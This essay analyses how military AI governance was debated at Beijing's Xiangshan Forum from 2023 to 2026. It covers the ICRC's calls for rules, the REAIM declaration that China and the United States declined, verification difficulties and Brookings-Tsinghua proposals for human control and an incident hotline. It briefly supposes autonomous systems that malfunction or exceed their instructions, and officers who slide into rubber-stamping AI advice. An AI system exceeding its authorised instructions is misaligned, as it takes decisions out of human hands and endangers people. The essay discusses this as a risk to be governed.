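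On 5 October 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly appealed to states to finish negotiating rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. The ICRC's vice-president, Gilles Carbonnier, repeated the appeal for rules in his keynote on 31 October. In *The critical importance of neutrality*, Carbonnier (2023) asked whether states and their armed forces wanted to surrender "life-and-death decisions to algorithms".

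China had launched its own plan that month, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting on its overseas infrastructure programme, according to a Tsinghua University page. The Initiative covers AI in general but includes a military clause. As restated in China's submission to the United Nations under General Assembly resolution 79/239, the clause asks all countries, especially major powers, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to developing and using military AI.

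According to the submission, China holds that people must remain ultimately responsible and must control the relevant weapon systems, and that military AI must comply with humanitarian law. China also holds that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority or to harm the legitimate security interests of others, and that they should reduce the risk of proliferation without obstructing innovation or peaceful uses.

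Davison welcomed China's interest and saw a link between its "people-centred" approach and the ICRC's "human-centred" one. He also saw a parallel in how China divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones to ban and "acceptable" ones to regulate. China Daily dropped that sentence from its version, probably for length, since it also cut a passage about Xi Jinping's meeting with the ICRC's president.

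The Chinese and ICRC plans are less alike than they look. Both have a banned class and a regulated class, but the ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon aimed at people, while the definition that Allen criticized in 2018 left China's banned class almost empty. Observers could also check whether an army had bought a prohibited weapon much more easily than they could show that a government's attitude was not "prudent". However, the Chinese text addresses the balance of power between states, which the ICRC's leaves out. An army could obey every ICRC rule and still alarm its rivals by using AI to gain a large advantage.

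The other speakers' remarks at the 2023 session are unknown. CGTN put AI in the headline of its closing report but included nothing about the AI discussion. Even less is recorded about 2024. Lavi's assessment for INSS confirms that AI was on the programme, but the published accounts do not include the arguments. Coverage that year was often about contacts between the Chinese and US militaries. *Beijing forum accumulates momentum for global security* (Ma, 2024), for example, opens with a conversation between a retired Chinese general and the head of the Pentagon's delegation.

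### 2025: new weapons and a "collective dilemma"

The opening day of the 2025 forum, 17 September, included two events on AI: a seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare, and an event on AI governance. At the seminar, Ahmed Saeed, who heads a Pakistani maritime institute, said, "Technological innovation cannot be stopped. What we can do is make it safe." *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025), a China Daily report, does not explain how Saeed would make it safe. Saeed and an Armenian speaker, Stepan Grigoryan, vouched for China's peaceful intentions after that month's weapons parade.

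You Guangrong, of the Academy of Military Sciences, argued that unmanned and AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and non-military uses. He concluded that countries should cooperate on governing AI and stay open to technology instead of isolating themselves. He was right about the blurring, since the same software can guide a delivery drone and a bomber. But this also makes military AI hard to regulate, as the PLA scholar had warned in 2018, and openness does not solve that problem, because inspectors cannot tell from the software alone what its owner will do with it.

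The second event was a dialogue between Chinese and foreign experts on "AI Technology Development and Governance". Chen Zhimin, vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai, spoke there for the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2025), which he directs. He distinguished the risks inherent in AI models, such as biased data and decisions that nobody can explain, from the risks of misuse, such as crimes committed with deepfakes. In *Ruminations & Ragers*, the analyst Anushka Saxena relays this from a Chinese newspaper interview and calls his tone pessimistic.

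Chen's "collective dilemma" is that countries face these risks together but regulate them separately. Jiang (2025), in *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades*, published in China Daily two months after the forum, gives the fullest account of this argument. In this account, different national approaches produce incompatible standards, which deepen the digital divide. A few rich countries and companies also monopolize the core resources and restrict technology exports, which holds back developing countries and further reduces their influence over the agenda and the standards. Chen's remedies were a leading role for the United Nations and more open-source AI, which others can use and adapt. He cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example.

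Chen's account combines two problems that need different solutions. Only the first is a collective dilemma. Incompatible standards hurt nearly everyone, so most countries have a reason to agree on common ones. The second problem is a conflict of interest, because the countries and companies that control the core resources benefit from that control, and a meeting at the United Nations offers them little reason to give it up. Chen described this conflict from China's side, contrasting Chinese openness with the approach of American companies.

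As Chen said, open source would help poorer countries get AI. But it would also make military misuse harder to prevent, because developers cannot control who adapts a model once they publish it. Chen's proposal would make it harder to enforce the limits on proliferation that China's submission to the United Nations calls for. Neither China Daily report mentions anyone raising this problem.

Song Haitao, another Chinese speaker, did discuss military AI. He called its governance a "basic consensus" and wanted it done under the United Nations. Jiang describes him as president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but Li and Saxena both say he is at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is probably right. Song also predicted that a future "super AI" would definitely develop an independent consciousness. Jiang reports no evidence from Song for this prediction,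 and the case for military rules doesn't depend on it.

Carbonnier made the most specific proposal of 2025 outside both events, in a plenary keynote on 19 September. He called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, with specific prohibitions and restrictions, and said states must not leave decisions about life and death to sensors and algorithms alone. He also misnamed CIISS, thanking the "China Institute for International Studies" for organizing the forum.

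A year later Xie (2026), a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, claimed that participants in earlier forums had reached a "basic consensus" on keeping technology under human control and international rules. The claim appeared in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* ("Steer AI towards good, build a security barrier together"), a commentary in the PLA's newspaper. His two examples are Carbonnier and Lampros Stergioulas, a professor in The Hague who holds a UNESCO chair and had compared the threat from militarized AI to that from nuclear weapons. Neither man speaks for a country with an army, while Zeng Yi, who represented an arms maker, had looked forward to AI dominating command.

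The forum gave more attention to rules after 2019, at least in its titles and in the speeches that Chinese media chose to report. But the 2025 seminar was still about how technology changes war, and the arguments made in 2018 and 2019 already included reasons for having rules. Too little was published from 2023 and 2024 to tell whether the discussion itself shifted steadily.

In 2026, the year the ICRC and the United Nations had set as their deadline for a treaty, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, Robin Geiss, conceded in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agreed on applying humanitarian law to AI weapons and on keeping human control over the use of force. This is close to the consensus Xie describes, but it does not settle which weapons states would have to give up.

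## AI at the September 2026 forum

Just before the 2026 forum, Xie, the researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that AI had become more prominent on the agenda. AI was a topic in the opening-day interviews, the parallel sessions and the closed seminars. The open discussions are better documented than those of any earlier year. Chinese state media provided most of the coverage, and Reuters reported warnings from foreign officials.

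### The session on AI safety governance

The main AI event, "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance", took place on 15 September. The 2023 session had nearly the same title, with "security" instead of "safety". The change may only reflect translation, since the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either.

Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who directs a strategy institute at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, moderated the session. His guests were Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general and assistant foreign minister from the United Arab Emirates, and Vladimir Norov, a former foreign minister of Uzbekistan and former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security bloc that includes China and Russia. Feng and Shen covered the session in English for the Global Times. Xie Luying (2026), a reporter for the state news site China.com.cn, covered it in Chinese in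 *与会人士呼吁凝聚共识，推动人工智能向善发展* ("Participants call for consensus on steering AI towards good"). Neither article mentions any disagreement.

Zhu said the central problem was how to set limits on AI development so that the technology stays safe and under control. He wanted each country to do its part and people to remain accountable for what AI does.

Norov argued for the world AI cooperation organization that China has proposed. He said countries are building their own AI industries and rules, but the risks cross borders and spread between sectors, so no country can contain them alone. A common body, in his view, would make the rules less fragmented. He also called it "an institution for human oversight" that would supervise how AI develops, which is a broader role than human control of weapons.

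The proposed organization may not be able to do that job. Xie of the Academy calls it a standing platform for cooperation and governance, and a platform can help its members agree on standards without having any power to inspect those members. Norov does not explain in either account of the session what powers the organization would have, or whether they would apply to its members' armed forces. Without an answer about the armed forces, it is hard to know whether the proposal has much to do with military AI.

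The organization is also part of a wider Chinese campaign. Xi Jinping's keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), was about global AI governance. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a specialist discussion hosted at Stanford, presents the conference as a crucial place for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development. Norov's praise at a Chinese military forum is therefore weak evidence of support elsewhere.

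He also argued that countries leading in AI should be more open about their technology and do more to control risks that cross borders, while developing countries should get infrastructure, training and expertise so that they don't become dependent. He considered a complete ban on military AI unrealistic but insisted that every country keep it under human control. He worried that autonomous weapons, drones that identify their own targets and false AI outputs could cause military misjudgments. He therefore proposed a system, modelled on nuclear arms control, through which governments, companies and research institutes would share information about high-risk military AI.

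A 1988 agreement provides a precedent. Under it, Washington and Moscow notify each other before they launch long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. But satellites and radar can detect an unannounced launch and can't detect a new targeting program, so a notification system for AI would depend much more on honesty than the one for missiles does. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as high-risk.

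Al Ketbi proposed that governments set clear red lines, especially for AI in military operations, that companies take responsibility for their products, and that experts verify that everybody complies. He wanted security audits of multinational AI companies that operate in conflict areas, and public answers about "who developed the technology, who is using it and for what purpose". He thought countries could cooperate in this way and still keep sovereignty over their own AI.

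The audits are the most practical part, since a government can make them a condition of doing business. But they would miss military laboratories, including any at Zhu's own university. The verification step is weaker because governments would be writing the red lines for systems their own armies use. The experts would need access to secret programs, and someone other than the programs' owner would have to appoint them. The published accounts of Al Ketbi's remarks address neither problem.

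### False outputs, lost control and missing rules

The eight parallel sessions ran on the afternoon of 16 September. Pei Yongzhen (2026), a reporter for the PLA's newspaper, visited those on arms control, space and military uses of emerging technology, and described them together in *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道* ("Facing risks and challenges, seeking solutions"). The emerging technology session took up a subject from the May navigator meeting. Pei often reports an opinion without saying who held it or in which session, so the article is a better source on participants' shared worries than on their disagreements.

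One worry was AI "hallucination", in which a model produces false output that looks as convincing as true output. Suppose a commander uses AI to summarize thousands of sensor reports, and the summary includes a missile battery that doesn't exist. He has no time to read the reports, so he can't check the summary against them. If the battery seems about to fire, he may order a strike on an enemy that was doing nothing.

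Shang Shimin, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institution, said that people were ceding control over technology without noticing. This danger is subtler than a weapon that acts alone. An officer may have to approve every strike, but if the software's advice has been right many times in a row, the officer may begin to approve it without thinking. The rules would still require human control, but the officer would no longer exercise it. In 2018 Zeng Yi had looked forward to AI dominating command; Shang was warning about a milder version of the same thing.

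Zhao Weibin, a researcher in the forum's secretariat, complained that there was too much "soft law", meaning declarations and principles that states can ignore without legal consequences, and no "hard law", which is binding. She said that space law had not developed since the 1960s and 1970s and that no binding rules for cyberspace had gained general acceptance. Several other experts thought the same was true of emerging technologies in general.

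The complaint is fair if it means that no treaty deals specifically with military AI. But existing humanitarian law already binds armies that use AI, as China acknowledges in its submission to the United Nations. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative is also soft law. Zhao also insisted that "exclusive" rules must not replace generally accepted ones and that all countries should write the rules together. Involving all countries would probably delay the hard law she wants, because a treaty that needs everyone's consent is easy to block.

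Speakers in several sessions complained of unequal access. Pei reports a fear that emerging technology could become a game for rich countries and rich people, and quotes Norov, who also spoke that day, as saying that the technology gap had become a security problem. Zhao wanted developing countries to have a say in the rules, while Norov wanted them to have the technology and skills. Sharing technology and skills would help their hospitals and schools, but it would also give more armies AI that somebody would have to monitor.

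### Why AI is harder to verify than warheads

Guo Xiaobing, who heads the arms control centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, said that nuclear arms control has mature treaties with established ways to check compliance. In emerging fields, Guo said, the technology changes quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and is in the hands of many actors, so the rules lag behind and compliance is hard to check.

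A comparison with missiles makes the problem more concrete. Two states that want to limit missiles can agree on a number, declare what they have and let inspectors count the silos and launchers. Satellites help, since a silo is large and takes a long time to build. Each step is harder with AI:

- **Counting.** Engineers can copy a program in minutes and delete it just as fast, so a limit on the number of copies means little.
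- **Identifying.** Inspectors can't tell civilian from military software by its code, the difficulty that You Guangrong's argument ran into in 2025.
- **Checking over time.** A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update may turn the first into the second after the inspectors have left.
- **Finding the owners.** Few organizations can build a nuclear warhead, but companies, universities and individual programmers all write AI software.

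The data centres that train the largest models are easier to find, but a small chip on board can run a drone's targeting software.

Francesca Giovannini, who runs a nuclear policy project at Harvard, asked the same question on 15 September: "How do you trace AI?" Her answer was "behavioral arms control", which would regulate what countries do rather than the technology itself. Xu Xiaoxuan (2026) reports her remarks in *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum*, an article for the state site China.org.cn. Giovannini thought a similar approach might work in space.

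Behavioural arms control avoids the counting problem and suits rules whose violation leaves evidence. If two countries promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems with AI, the victim will probably notice an attack, even if proving who did it takes time. But the approach doesn't help much with verifying human control, the rule that most speakers wanted, because an outsider who sees a missile hit a building can't tell whether an officer chose the target, approved it in half a second or never saw it.

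David Santoro, head of the Pacific Forum, an American research institute, told the newspaper's Feng and Shen outside the AI session that AI arms control was not yet possible. He thought the best available course was dialogue, so that each side could learn how the other saw and used the technology. If arms control means limits that others can verify, Guo's reasons support Santoro's view. Giovannini may be describing what governments could try in the meantime, in which case Giovannini and Santoro don't really disagree.

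Pei ends more optimistically, claiming that emerging fields have enough technical solutions and lack only platforms for dialogue and a consensus on action. Guo's remarks in the same article suggest otherwise. Verification is partly a technical problem, and people will still need a way to check on each other even if they talk more.

### Warnings from officials and the defence minister's speech

Several foreign delegates worried about speed. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said that technology was "compressing the strategic timeline", because AI speeds up decisions while disinformation can destroy public trust before a government responds. Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, thought that building an international order was more urgent than who would be most powerful. Jürg Lauber, a vice-president of the ICRC, repeated its call for human judgment and control over the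 use of force, and also mentioned some benefits of AI. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*, a Reuters report (Chu, 2026), adds that representatives of Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos shared the concern. A senior Pentagon official attended, but the report quotes no American official on AI.

Dong Jun, China's defence minister, raised AI in his keynote on 16 September. The Chinese service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, published the longest extracts in *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026) ("China's defence minister attends the 2026 Xiangshan Forum"). According to Sputnik, Dong warned that emerging fields carried hidden dangers of military misuse and of risks that spread across boundaries. He said countries should prepare early by holding security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and should assess risks together, share experience and make rules so that new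 technology benefits everyone.

The Shanghai outlet Knews reported nearly the same words, and Singapore's CNA put the call for dialogue in its headline, *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Xinhua's short summary of the speech mentions only stronger security governance in "emerging fields", without naming AI.

Dong's call for rule-making went further than Santoro's call for dialogue. But in the extracts that Sputnik published, Dong did not ask for a treaty, propose a red line, mention human control or offer any new limit on the PLA. AI was a small part of his speech, which was largely about hegemony, development and partnerships between armed forces.

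### The declaration that China and the United States declined

Seven months before the forum, China and the United States opted out of a declaration that included some of these ideas. It came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea lead the summit series. Signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The 20 principles are not legally binding. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day.

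*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an RSIS commentary from Singapore, shows that documents from earlier summits had broader support. The 2026 total below comes from a later list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Summit | Document | Endorsements | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
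| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | no | yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | no | no |

Chu reported that officials from Pakistan, Thailand, Malaysia, Bangladesh and Laos voiced concern to the forum. Of these countries, only Pakistan is on the Spanish list, but the other four may be missing only because they didn't attend or hadn't decided.

China's stated position overlaps with much of the declaration it declined to sign. Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department led the Chinese delegation in Spain. He restated the principles of China's UN submission, including prudence and human control of weapons, according to the ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces in English. He said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not join an arms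 race.

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, took the same position at a UN meeting on 15 June. He called military AI an irreversible trend and asked for a framework with universal participation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Neither Waldersee's report nor the Chinese readout includes a reason from either government for declining. The fullest explanation comes from Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, whose analysis Geopolitechs relays. Jin thinks China found terms like "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in a Western lead. He adds that China is catching up in military AI and wants to remain free to develop it. He thinks the United States refused because it feared losing its technological lead and was reluctant to write rules with countries like China.

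These are a journalist's inferences, and some are weak. Jin writes that Washington rejected "binding" rules, but the declaration was not binding. The complaint about vagueness is also odd, because Beijing's own main demand, for "prudence", is vague. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, an adviser on the process, gave Reuters nearly the opposite explanation for the general reluctance, saying that some states were uncomfortable because the policies had become more concrete. The most believable of Jin's reasons is the admission that China wants room to develop its own systems, partly because it does not make Beijing look good.

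Both Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, arming gives each of two rivals an advantage if the other holds back and protection if the other arms, so both arm, although both would be safer if neither did. Verification could let each side hold back on condition that it saw the other doing so, but Guo thinks AI makes verification very difficult.

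The dilemma explains why states avoid binding limits better than it explains why they refuse a voluntary declaration, since a government could sign one and arm anyway. China signed the 2023 text and the United States signed the first two, so neither had an objection in principle to non-binding declarations. Politics may better explain the refusals. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

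RSIS notes that the declaration left out a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which an expert commission had recommended. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk or abstained. China and the United States were among them, although Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

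### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

A separate channel between the United States and China produced more detailed proposals in the week before the forum. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published them through Brookings as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS have run since 2019. The Reuters account, carried by AsiaOne as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), does not mention CIISS, the forum's co-host.

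Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim could have minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. These rules resemble what Giovannini called behavioural arms control, because they restrict particular acts rather than the software.

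Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both governments could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different levels of autonomy. The same risk applies to every promise of human control made in Beijing.

His last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an attack, and the two systems could escalate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

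Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. An AI incident might leave only minutes to respond, so a new hotline would help only if Beijing let the officer who answers speak without waiting for instructions.

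Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by 17 September, when the forum closed. Government talks on AI were planned, and Xi was expected in Washington a week later to meet Donald Trump.
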